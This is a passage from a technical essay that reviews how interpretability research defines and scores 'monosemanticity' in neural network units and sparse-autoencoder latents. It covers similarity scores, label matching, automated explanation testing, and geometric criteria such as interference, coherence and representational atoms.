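The numerator is the number of latents active on both images, and the other two terms count the latents active on only one. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, so the similarity is the number of shared latents divided by the number active on either image. If one image activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and branches, they share three of five latents, so the similarity is 0.6. The Tversky Monosemanticity Score of the wings latent is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

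Filus and Pokuciński tested the Tversky score on 18 SAEs for each of three vision models. For DINOv3 it mostly agreed with the MonoSemanticity score, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. For CLIP the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. They also trained a classifier on the latents and measured how much accuracy on a class fell when they deleted the latents most relevant to it. SAEs with higher average scores tended to lose more accuracy. The Tversky score predicted this drop better than the MonoSemanticity score for CLIP, but slightly worse for DINOv3.

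Sparsity may explain part of these results. If each image has ten active latents, two images that share only the latent being scored have a similarity of 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active latents, the similarity is 1/127, or less than 0.01. Sparser SAEs therefore have a higher minimum similarity, and they also tended to lose more accuracy when only a few latents were deleted.

The score also depends on what else appears in the images. A latent for wings scores well because beaks and feathers usually appear in the same pictures. A latent for the colour red could have just as clear a meaning but score badly, because red things appear in many kinds of pictures. Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge that the method suits natural images, where the same concepts tend to appear together, and they suggest a second check for latents that fire together without a meaningful connection.

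### Alike by what standard?

Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others. A cat's face and the front of a car, for example, are both roughly symmetrical, with a shiny round thing on each side of the middle. Saying that a unit's inputs are alike is therefore incomplete without saying how they are alike.

When an encoder is used to measure how similar inputs are, the result depends on the encoder's own concepts. If the encoder doesn't distinguish two species of mushroom, a unit that fires for both will score as well as a unit that fires for one. The Tversky score has the same problem without an encoder, because it measures similarity using the SAE's dictionary. If that dictionary draws poor distinctions between inputs, the similarity measurements will be poor too.

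In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) studied networks that turn a latitude and longitude into a list of numbers. They scored SAE latents by how similar the pictures taken at the activating locations look, and by how close together those locations are. One latent fired at locations in the Middle East whose pictures showed a wedding canopy and a dance scene. Another fired for farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. Betti and colleagues call these latents "regional polysemantic", which is right if the standard is how the pictures look. But the networks take coordinates as input, and by the geographic standard each latent has a single meaning, namely a region.

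The standard can also miss a meaning that people find obvious. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, adapted the MonoSemanticity score to a system that recommends clothes on Amazon. They treated two products as similar if the recommender's embeddings for them were similar, and those embeddings are based on which customers rated which products. One latent had a clear label, women's apparel, yet its score was among the lowest. Alfasi and colleagues conclude that the score and the label's coherence are complementary but distinct.

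A defender can reply that every definition of meaning needs some standard, and that this one at least makes its standard explicit. Anyone who doubts the choice of encoder can recompute the score with another. That seems fair, but it means that a unit is monosemantic only by the standard of a particular encoder, such as DINOv2, and may not count as monosemantic by the standard of another.

### Broad and abstract meanings

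A unit that detects things that come in threes might fire for a traffic light, a clover leaf and a trio of singers. It would have one meaning, but few encoders would give those pictures similar embeddings. The same problem affects units for broad concepts, but less severely.

Pach and colleagues' results show this effect in a Matryoshka SAE trained on pictures of plants and animals. In this kind of SAE, the first small group of latents has to reconstruct the activations on its own, and each later, larger group refines the result. The early groups tended to learn broader concepts, judged by how far up the tree of life one has to go to find a common ancestor for the species in the activating pictures. Latents in the first group scored 0.06 on average, and those in the last group scored 0.24.

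Linguists would say the score doesn't distinguish generality from homonymy. Suppose two pictures of cats have a similarity of 0.7, two pictures of cars also have a similarity of 0.7, and a picture of a cat and a picture of a car have a similarity of 0. A unit that fires equally often for cats and cars scores about 0.35. If pictures of assorted animals have an average similarity of 0.3, a unit for animals in general scores lower than the unit for cats and cars. A unit that fires on only two nearly identical pictures scores almost 1, which may be why the best latent in each of Pach and colleagues' largest SAEs scored 1.00.

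The pattern of similarities can separate these cases better than their average can. The cat and car pictures would form two tight clumps, while the animals would be more spread out. But two clumps don't always mean a neuron is polysemantic, since InceptionV1's dog-head neuron, which isn't, would also show one clump of left-facing heads and one of right-facing heads.

A better reply is to use a judge who can work out the relevant respect from the examples. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed a person or a language model four text passages that activated a latent and one that did not, and asked for the odd one out, so nobody had to put the latent's meaning into words. The researchers served as the human judges and were right 65 percent of the time over 56 latents, where guessing would give 20 percent. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5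 largely agreed with them about which latents were easy, with a correlation of about 0.84. A version that needed less compute, using a small encoder to compare the passages, correlated with the human results at only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the encoder's size and its difficulty in attending to the particular words that activate the latent.

The odd-one-out test can miss a rare second meaning. If a second, unrelated meaning accounts for a tenth of a latent's activations, all four examples will show the main meaning about two thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and the judge will see no sign of the second.

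### The interpretability illusion

Inputs can also look alike because of how researchers chose them. As a shortcut, researchers often look only at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on a language model that Google released in 2018. When they used questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the final layer were about the meaning of songs. When they used Wikipedia, the neuron's top sentences described historical events and began with a date. When they used novels, the top sentences described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have reached a simple but probably wrong interpretation.

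The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14 percent of sets chosen at random. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions in activation space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82 percent of sets. The study covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but it is enough to show that a pattern in the ten sentences that most activate a unit is weak evidence that the unit is special.

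Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. Nearby sentences in that space tend to be about similar things, so the extreme ones often resemble each other whatever the direction stands for. And annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The researchers did find some directions in BERT along which the frequency of a word changed steadily in all four datasets, so they don't rule out meaningful directions. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

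Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues later found a related problem within a single dataset when they looked at strong, medium and weak activations of SAE latents for images. One latent fired most strongly for surgeons and operating theatres, but it also fired less strongly for shoes and football. Its MonoSemanticity score ranked 392nd out of 8,192, in the top 5%.

Results for text are better. In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, accuracy was up to 20 points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so much more weakly or strongly than the rest. When the odd one out was among the weakest examples and the others were among the strongest, a language model picked it out 51 percent of the time. If a latent simply detected whether one thing was present, strength should make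 no difference and the model should have to guess. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both monosemantic and simple yes-or-no detectors. A latent could still have one meaning that comes in degrees, though they found no clear evidence of that pattern either.

The MonoSemanticity score is less vulnerable to this illusion than a top-ten list, because it covers every image. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on ten images and 0.1 on a thousand others. Pairs of strong images then make up less than 1 percent of the total weight, so the unit won't score well if only its strongest images resemble each other. It is less clear that it should score badly, because some weak activations may be interference from other features, which a researcher might reasonably ignore. The cutoff for ignoring them is another choice that affects how many meanings a unit has.

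### Training networks to score well

If similarity is a good test, one could train SAEs to pass it. The obstacle was the cost of comparing every pair of images. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues removed it by rewriting the top of the formula as

Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ = ½ (‖Σ aₙ **h**ₙ‖² − Σ aₙ²)

where **h**ₙ is the embedding of image *n*, scaled to length 1. The sums on the right run over single images, and the bottom of the formula simplifies in a similar way. Scoring 65,536 images took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes. They could then add a term to the training objective, called MonoLoss, that falls as the average score in each batch of images rises.

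For one type of SAE trained on CLIP, the average score rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variance the SAE reconstructed fell by less than one percentage point. As a separate check, the researchers measured *class purity*, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common ImageNet category. Class purity rose in all 12 combinations of vision model and SAE type, with the largest increase from 0.152 to 0.723. In most of the examples they show, latents trained with MonoLoss respond to one subject, such as cats or jellyfish, even when they fire weakly.

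These are large gains, but purity favours narrow units for the same reason the score does. A latent for animals in general would have low purity because ImageNet divides animals into hundreds of categories. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing broad meanings with narrow ones. Latents were also lost, with nearly 40 percent scoring zero at the strongest setting on one vision model.

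Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used MonoLoss to fine-tune ordinary image classifiers, which raised accuracy by up to 0.6 percentage points on ImageNet. But when they applied it directly to a classifier's last layer, the network overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high, and they had to add an extra layer to prevent this.

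## One meaning as a match to a human concept

On the second definition, a unit that responds to things that come in threes has one meaning, because people have a concept that covers them all. It would score poorly on similarity, since clover leaves and traffic lights look nothing alike.

The definition has two forms. Researchers can start from a concept they have labelled, such as Arabic script, and check that the unit fires when the concept is present and not when it is absent. Or they can start from the unit, write a short description of when it fires, and check that the description predicts its activations on new inputs. Both forms require people to have words for what the unit detects.

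### The Arabic-script latent

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that fires for text in Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. This concept is unusually easy to label because computers store each script's characters in known ranges of codes. The researchers could therefore score every *token* (a word or piece of a word that the model reads as one item) by how much more likely it was to appear in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole.

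Two measures describe how well a unit matches a concept: *precision*, the share of the unit's firings on which the concept is present, and *sensitivity*, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit fires. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of those on which the latent fired, so the latent's overall precision was 81 percent, and it fired on at most about three in 10,000 of the tokens that were not in Arabic script. Precision was 25 percent for the weakest activations and 98 percent for those above 5.

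The latent's sensitivity was lower. In a random sample of text, it failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another latent for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. When the model reads one character as two tokens, the latent typically fires only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, its activations had a correlation of 0.74 with the label, which reflects both precision and sensitivity. No neuron matched the label nearly as well. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples contained it.

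Bricken and colleagues chose this latent because its concept was easy to label, so it is good evidence that a latent can pass the test, but not that most do. The other latents they chose show that a poor match can result from a flawed label. Their latent for DNA sequences had a correlation of 0.8 with a label that recognised strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the disagreements they examined, the text was DNA and the label had missed it, for example because of a space between groups of letters. A latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, had a correlation of only 0.38. The researchers attribute this mostly to the label, which also covered hexadecimal strings, for which there is a separate latent.

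They consider precision more important than sensitivity for ruling out polysemanticity. That seems right, because a unit that fires for only part of a concept can still have only one meaning.

### Rare concepts and broad labels

Precision is hard to achieve for rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present on 0.1 percent of tokens, and a unit fires on 90 percent of those and on 0.1 percent of the rest. In a million tokens, this gives:

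| | Unit fires | Unit is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Concept absent | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |

Only 900 of the unit's 1,899 firings are correct, a precision of about 47 percent, even though the unit is wrong on very few tokens overall. If a researcher instead tests it on 1,000 tokens with the concept and 1,000 without it, the unit will fire correctly about 900 times and wrongly about once, for a precision of 99.9 percent. A precision figure therefore means little without the concept's frequency in the test data.

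The 47 percent also doesn't show whether the unit has one meaning, so someone has to read the 999 false alarms to find out. If they are scattered over all kinds of text, they are probably noise, but if they are all in Korean, the unit has a second meaning that is slightly more common than the first.

Using only precision or only sensitivity favours the wrong labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a hypothetical neuron that fires only for pets, tested on six pictures of animals. It fires on three of them, two of pet dogs and one of a pet cat. "Animal" has perfect precision, because every firing is on an animal, but the neuron misses half of the animals. "Dog" has perfect sensitivity, because the neuron fires on both dogs, but one of its three firings is on the cat. (The paper swaps the two terms, because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's firing.) *Intersection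 over union* combines the two measures by dividing the number of pictures with both the concept and a firing by the number with either. It gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. If the list of labels had not included "pet", however, "dog" would have scored highest, and the neuron would have looked like a slightly unreliable dog detector.

### Scores that use labels

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, proposed a Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) that asks whether one latent has a concept to itself. It has three steps:

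1. Take texts with and without the concept, find the single latent that best separates them, and record its accuracy, *a*₀.
2. Remove that latent and record the accuracy of the best one left, *a*₁. If the concept was only in the first latent, accuracy should fall to chance.
3. Put the latent back and add others one at a time, recording the accuracy *c*ᵢ each time, until the classification is nearly perfect. If the first latent captured the whole concept, the others should not help.

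The last two steps give a local and a global score, and the FMS combines them:

local = 2(*a*₀ − *a*₁)

global = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *a*₀)

FMS = *a*₀ × (local + global)/2

The factor of 2 is there because guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so accuracy can fall by at most 0.5. For one SAE trained on Meta's Llama 3 model, *a*₀ was 0.75, the local score 0.10 and the global score 0.79, which gives an FMS of about a third.

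Härle and colleagues tested 26 concepts: toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers. Ordinary SAEs had an average FMS of 0.27. Their best latents were right 70 percent of the time, and removing the best one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. They also trained "guided" SAEs, reserving a latent for each concept and using the labels to train it to fire for that concept. The guided SAEs scored 0.52, and ordinary SAEs needed 41 latents on average to match their accuracy.

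The results are good evidence that ordinary SAEs spread these concepts over many latents, but weaker evidence about whether each latent has one meaning. If an SAE had two identical latents that both detected Shakespearean style perfectly and nothing else, removing one would not change the accuracy, and the FMS would be 0.5. Conversely, a latent that fires for both toxic language and cake recipes could score 1 if the test data contained no recipes. Low scores are also hard to interpret. An SAE with no information about a concept would score 0.25, because its accuracy would be 0.5 and neither removing nor adding latents would change it.

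Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, start from the unit and ask how differently it responds to several concepts. They first counted overlaps. For each of four parts of speech, they took the 80 neurons of Google's Gemma 2 model with the highest average activation, and about 38 percent of these were the same for all four. For the latents of an SAE, the figure was about 18 percent. But they argue that a unit can respond to several concepts and still separate them, if it responds to each with a different strength. They therefore compare the full distributions of its activations:

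D = √{[H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k}

Here fᵢ is the distribution of the unit's activations on inputs with concept *i*, M is the average of the *k* distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. On DBpedia, a collection of texts in 14 categories, the average was 0.405 for Gemma's neurons, 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. SAEs also scored higher on the other four datasets.

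This score measures how well a unit's activations separate concepts, which is different from whether the unit has one meaning. A unit that fires weakly for sport, moderately for business and strongly for science would score a perfect 1 if the ranges never overlapped. Sport, business and science are not points on any obvious scale, so the unit is unlike a thermometer, which has one meaning although each reading stands for a different temperature. The scores of the SAEs may also be inflated, because Fereidouni and colleagues assign a 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept. A latent that fired only once in the whole dataset would meet that condition, and large SAEs tend to have many latents that rarely fire.

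Both scores can only detect meanings that somebody has labelled.

### Writing and testing descriptions

Without labels, researchers can describe each unit after looking at what activates it. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a way to automate this:

1. Collect passages on which the unit fires, and record its activation on each token.
2. Show some of them to a language model, the *explainer*, and ask for a short description of what the unit responds to.
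3. Give only the description to a language model, which predicts the unit's activation on each token of new passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations, usually by their correlation.

Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude for both roles. They took half of the passages from across the latent's whole range to avoid testing only the strongest activations. Claude's descriptions predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons. One of the researchers also rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale where anything above 8 was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

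Predicting the unit's activation on every token takes a lot of compute, so there are versions that take less. In *detection*, the model only predicts whether a passage activates the unit. In *fuzzing*, it classifies whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description.

A high score does not guarantee that the description is any good. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE latents, for 500 latents of GPT-2. The site usually crops an activating passage so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. Chen found that a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, and never looks at the description, had an accuracy of 97.9 percent, against 83.8 percent for the language models. (The site does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from its code.)

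The language models don't seem to have relied on this shortcut, though few of the test items could have revealed it. On passages cropped at random places, one model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a rule that ignores the descriptions would score.

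SAEs whose core components stay frozen at random values also do well on this kind of test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), language models could describe the latents of these SAEs about as well as those of fully trained SAEs, and many of the frozen SAEs' latents seemed to stand for a single abstract concept.

### Ranking examples by strength

These tests can also miss a rare second meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical latent that fires for mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90 percent chance of containing neither. The description "Socrates" would then seem perfect, because predicting that the latent never fires would be correct for every token in the sample.

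Their alternative, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), sorts each latent's inputs into low, medium and high activation and takes one example from each group. A language model judge sees the description and the three examples without their activations, then ranks the examples from weakest to strongest activation. The score is the share of questions on which the judge gets the whole order right, and guessing would score one in six. For all 80 artificial features tested, DAME scored the correct description above one that swapped medium and high activations. Predicting the activation on a fixed scale did so for 67 features, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

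DAME also accounts for a latent's *dominance*, which Zhang and Wang define as its average share of the SAE's total activation on an input. In SAEs with thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8 percent of the activation. An equal-weight average over all latents gives these ten almost no weight, although misreading one of them would distort the interpretation of many inputs.

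The researchers applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 latents. The judge ranked the examples correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest, compared with 16.7 percent expected from guessing. Zhang and Wang conclude that dominant latents are systematically less monosemantic. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 2.3 percentage points, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it.

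The gap also depends on the type of SAE. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK SAEs and 5.1 for TopK SAEs, both of which fix how many latents can be active, but only 1.1 for standard ReLU SAEs. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no such gap, and their dominant latents scored slightly but not significantly higher than the rest. Zhang and Wang suspect that their training settings left too many latents active in these two types. On artificial data, where they directly controlled how many latents were active, JumpReLU had the largest gap.

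It is less clear that ranking accuracy measures monosemanticity. The description "Arabic script" is no help in ranking three Arabic passages, so a latent with one clear meaning could score badly if its strength varied for other reasons. And the description "Socrates or Los Angeles" might score well although it names two unrelated things. Zhang and Wang accept that any score of this kind is limited by the judge. They therefore also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts and checked, without a judge, whether each latent fired within a single concept. Dominant latents did worse there too, which makes the general finding more believable. (They were also more likely to have near-duplicates, some of which fire for one concept in different contexts, a pattern called feature sharding.)

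### Is "dog" one concept?

All these tests assume that people can tell one concept from several. Lewis Smith doubts this, and the answer to his question about "dog" and its breeds changes the scores. Suppose a unit fires for every dog and nothing else, and the test data contain 20 breeds in equal numbers. Its precision is 100 percent for the label "dog" but only 5 percent for each breed label, which makes it look like a unit with 20 meanings. A unit that fires for every greyhound and nothing else has 100 percent precision for both "greyhound" and "dog", but its sensitivity for "dog" is only 5 percent.

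A short English description can hide several meanings if few English words have only one, as Smith's other question suggests. For example, "the word 'bank'" would describe a unit that fires for both river banks and lenders, and a judge could use that description to predict the unit's activations perfectly. Researchers could list word senses instead of words, but they would then need to know how many senses "newspaper" or "knife" has, and dictionaries disagree. Smith grants that one unit can be more monosemantic than another, and that a network might have a simple representation of an everyday concept like "dog".

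People can also name any combination of things. If someone coins the word "socrangeles" for anything that is either Socrates or Los Angeles, Zhang and Wang's imaginary latent matches one concept perfectly. Plenty of ordinary words cover combinations too, such as "sibling" for a brother or a sister, so being a combination isn't enough to show that "socrangeles" is not a real concept. Which combinations have a name also depends on the language. An English speaker would give a unit for uncles a one-word label, while a Mandarin speaker might need to list five kinds of relative.

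The definition can also exclude features that have one meaning, because a network may use concepts that people lack. Smith's example is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. It has one simple job, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at those would struggle to describe it. A unit like this could have one meaning and still fail every test that requires a label. Likewise, Bricken and colleagues' annotator could not describe the typical neuron, but it may have one meaning that he didn't recognise rather than several.

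One reply is to limit the length of the description. A description that uses "socrangeles" must then include the word's definition, which is longer than "Socrates" or "Los Angeles" alone. This rules out the most artificial labels, but length depends on the language, as the Mandarin words for uncles show. A length limit also doesn't settle how much added accuracy justifies a longer description. "Arabic script" is short and roughly right for Bricken and colleagues' latent, while "Arabic script, except for the prefix 'al-' and the first part of split characters" is more accurate but hardly a concept anyone had before.

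Another reply is to choose the concepts to suit the researcher's purpose. Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, so "dog" can be one concept for a researcher studying how a network tells dogs from cats and many concepts for a researcher studying breeds. Härle and colleagues also say that a unit may have one meaning at one level of detail and several at another, and suggest that dividing toxicity into narrower concepts, such as hate speech and profanity, might raise its score. This answers Smith's question about dogs for practical purposes, but only by letting the researcher choose the answer. It also can't cover concepts that people lack, because nobody can include them in the set.

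*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* takes the more drastic view that having one meaning requires neither detecting a human concept nor fitting a short description. It instead requires that the unit correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the network's computation, and that dividing the unit further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. A unit could meet both requirements even if no one had a word for that variable.

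## One meaning as one separate, indivisible direction

Under a geometric definition, a unit has one meaning if it is a single direction in activation space that is distinct enough not to be confused with other directions and does not split into smaller ones. This definition does not depend on human vocabulary, so a direction for a chemical structure that no chemist has described could qualify.

### How much directions may overlap

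To see how far a feature shares its direction with others, Elhage and colleagues project all the other features onto it and add up the squares:

interference of feature *i* = Σ (**ŵ**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)², over all *j* ≠ *i*

Here **w**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, and **ŵ**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* scaled to length 1. If **w**ⱼ also has length 1, **ŵ**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them, or their *overlap*. The sum is 0 if feature *j* is perpendicular to all the others. Elhage and colleagues say that when the sum is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as feature *j* itself.

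If five directions of length 1 are evenly spaced in a plane, each has two neighbours 72 degrees away, with an overlap of 0.31, and two directions 144 degrees away, with an overlap of −0.81. Each direction's interference is 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or 1.5, so the total for all five is 7.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is the lowest possible total for five directions of length 1 in a plane.

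The figure of 1.5 makes the interference look worse than it is, because squaring removes the minus signs. If features range from 0 to 1, as in the toy networks, only the two neighbours can push the reading up, by at most 0.62 together. A ReLU removes the negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU also removes the false signal from one active neighbour, though it reduces a true signal of 1 to 0.69. A network can therefore distinguish the five features as long as only one is active at a time.

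A stricter test comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It uses the *coherence* μ, which is the largest overlap between any two directions, ignoring the sign. If at most *K* directions are active at once, the condition is

μ < 1/(2*K* − 1)

Suppose *K* directions of length 1 are active and the strongest has an activation of 1. A reading along that direction gives at least 1 − (*K* − 1)μ, because each of the others can cancel at most μ. A reading along an inactive direction gives at most *K*μ. The strongest direction is certain to give a larger reading than any inactive one if 1 − (*K* − 1)μ is greater than *K*μ, which rearranges to the condition above. When it holds, there is only one way to write the activations as a sum of *K* or fewer directions.

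The five directions in the plane have a coherence of 0.81, so they pass for *K* = 1, where the limit is 1, but fail for *K* = 2, where it is 1/3. The failure matters here because if both neighbours of a feature are active at 1, their sum is exactly that feature's own direction at a strength of 0.62. The activations are then the same as if the feature alone were active at 0.62.

Failing the condition does not always cause such confusion. Shi and colleagues explain that the condition guarantees that the directions are distinguishable, but other arguments can guarantee this too. Methods that search for the sparsest combination can work when the number of dimensions grows roughly in proportion to *K*, whereas a fixed linear readout may need nearly *K*² times some factor. A researcher with a powerful algorithm may therefore be able to distinguish two directions that the network's next layer confuses.

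### Representational atoms

In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) based their definition of a network's basic units on this condition. They call a set of directions *atoms* if the directions are all nearly perpendicular to one another and every list of activations is a sum of at most *K* of them.

Whether directions are perpendicular depends on the choice of axes, which, as with word embeddings, can change without affecting what the network does. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary product of two directions with their own:

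⟨**d**ᵢ, **d**ⱼ⟩ = **d**ᵢᵀ(**DD**ᵀ)⁻¹**d**ⱼ

**D** is a matrix with the atoms as its columns. The result stays the same when the axes change, as intended. But with exactly as many atoms as dimensions, any independent directions come out perfectly perpendicular, even two that are one degree apart by ordinary angles. The measure can only detect departures from perpendicular in dictionaries that have more atoms than dimensions.

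Such dictionaries can rarely meet the strict condition. Shi and colleagues' bound implies that 221,000 directions in 2,304 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.02, so the condition cannot hold once more than 24 are active. Hu and colleagues relax it by replacing the largest overlap with one that a share *q* of pairs do not exceed, and the largest number of active atoms with one that a share *q* of inputs do not exceed. *Stability* is the largest *q* at which this relaxed condition holds. A second score, *fidelity*, is the share of the activations' variance that the atoms reconstruct.

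Neurons had high fidelity and low stability in their tests, while published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 were more stable but less faithful. The best results came from a new type, the BiJumpReLU SAE, whose latents are active when their value is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, covering language models and image generators, its average stability was above 98 percent and its fidelity was between 85 and 97 percent. Hu and colleagues also prove that if a network's activations are sparse sums of nearly perpendicular atoms of suitable strengths, there are weights with which an SAE with such thresholds can reconstruct the activations exactly. The proof doesn't show that training finds those weights.

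Negative activations make it harder to count meanings. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks sometimes store two features in opposite directions. A BiJumpReLU SAE could represent both with one latent, positive for the first feature and negative for the second. That latent could be separate from all the others and still have two meanings.

To compare stability with monosemanticity, Hu and colleagues sampled ten units from each layer or stage they studied and up to ten random inputs that activated each unit. A unit's monosemanticity score was the largest share of those inputs that fit a single concept. A language model scored the text inputs, with manual checks, and people scored the images. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE type, the rank correlation between stability and monosemanticity was 0.71. Within individual models it ranged from 0.37 to 0.93.

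This correlation is decent evidence that stable dictionaries tend to have purer units, but much weaker evidence that separateness is the reason. Each of the 40 points is an average over a whole group of SAEs, so the correlation doesn't show whether the more separate atoms within one SAE are the purer ones. Stability also depends heavily on how many latents are active. In the main comparison, the TopK SAEs kept 50 latents active on each input, which sets the overlap limit at 1/99. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions overlap by less than that about 37 percent of the time, and the TopK SAEs for the Gemma model with 2,304 dimensions had a stability of 39 percent on Wikipedia. Their directions were therefore hardly more separate than random ones, and BiJumpReLU SAEs may score higher mainly because fewer of their latents are active at once.

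Even at a stability of 99.8 percent, an atom in a dictionary of 221,000 could overlap too much with more than 400 others.

Hu and colleagues then compared atoms with *sememes*, the elementary meanings that experts use to define words in a knowledge base called HowNet. For each of the 2,135 sememes that apply to at least two English entries, they searched all layers for the atom whose activating entries matched it best, then added atoms as long as the match improved. They measured the match by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect match. Only about 1 percent of sememes corresponded to a single atom, and most needed more than six. Sememes that apply to more entries tended to need more atoms.

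They conclude that atoms are finer than human concepts and combine to form them. That may be right, but a search that keeps adding small groups of words can approximate almost any larger group, whether or not the network represents that group as a unit. Running the same search on random groups of words would show how much of the match is due to the search. Whatever the result, a direction can score well on separateness without matching any human concept. Hu and colleagues call separateness necessary but not sufficient for monosemanticity.

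### Separate directions with several meanings

Being separate is not enough to give a direction one meaning. In Bricken and colleagues' model with a single neuron, training favours a neuron that fires for two of the four features. There is no other direction for it to overlap with, so its interference is zero, but it still has two meanings.

The effect grows with the number of features. If there are *n* equally common features, never present together, and the neuron fires for *k* of them, the loss is

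(*k*/*n*) ln *k* + ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) ln(*n* − *k*)

The loss is lowest when *k* is half of *n*. With eight features, the loss is 1.39 for a neuron with four meanings and 1.70 for a neuron with one.

Bricken and colleagues attribute neurons with several meanings to cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, which rewards any signal that narrows down the next word. Under squared error, neurons with one meaning can do as well as neurons with several, and sometimes better. SAEs are trained with squared error to reconstruct activations, so their latents should be less prone to having several meanings than the network's own neurons.

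Neurons can also have several meanings for reasons unrelated to a shortage of dimensions:

- **Rotation.** Two features may have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Shi and colleagues point out that each neuron then responds to both features, although the directions do not overlap at all.
- **Accidents of training.** Random starting weights may assign several features to one neuron, and a penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues that found this in networks with enough neurons for every feature.
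- **Features that are not directions.** Researchers at Conjecture, an AI company, multiplied the activations of one InceptionV1 layer by a constant, which leaves their direction unchanged, and found that the meaning changed in later layers.
- **Memorisation.** A network could in principle store facts as dense binary codes, much as a computer file does, and have no direction for any property.

The geometric definition works well for a rotation, because the directions can satisfy it even when the neurons don't. It doesn't apply to a network that stores information in a form other than directions.

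### Splitting and absorption

Indivisibility is harder to test than separateness. Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent split into three narrower latents in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes this feature splitting in terms of sets. The inputs that activate the broad latent are roughly the union of those that activate the narrow ones, and the narrow sets barely overlap.

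*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised split in which a broad latent is divided into narrow ones that all share its direction and differ only in when they fire. The split produces several units if each latent with its own conditions for firing counts as a unit, but there is still only one if a unit is a direction. The paper also proves that similarity in direction and similarity in firing place no limits on each other, so two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together.

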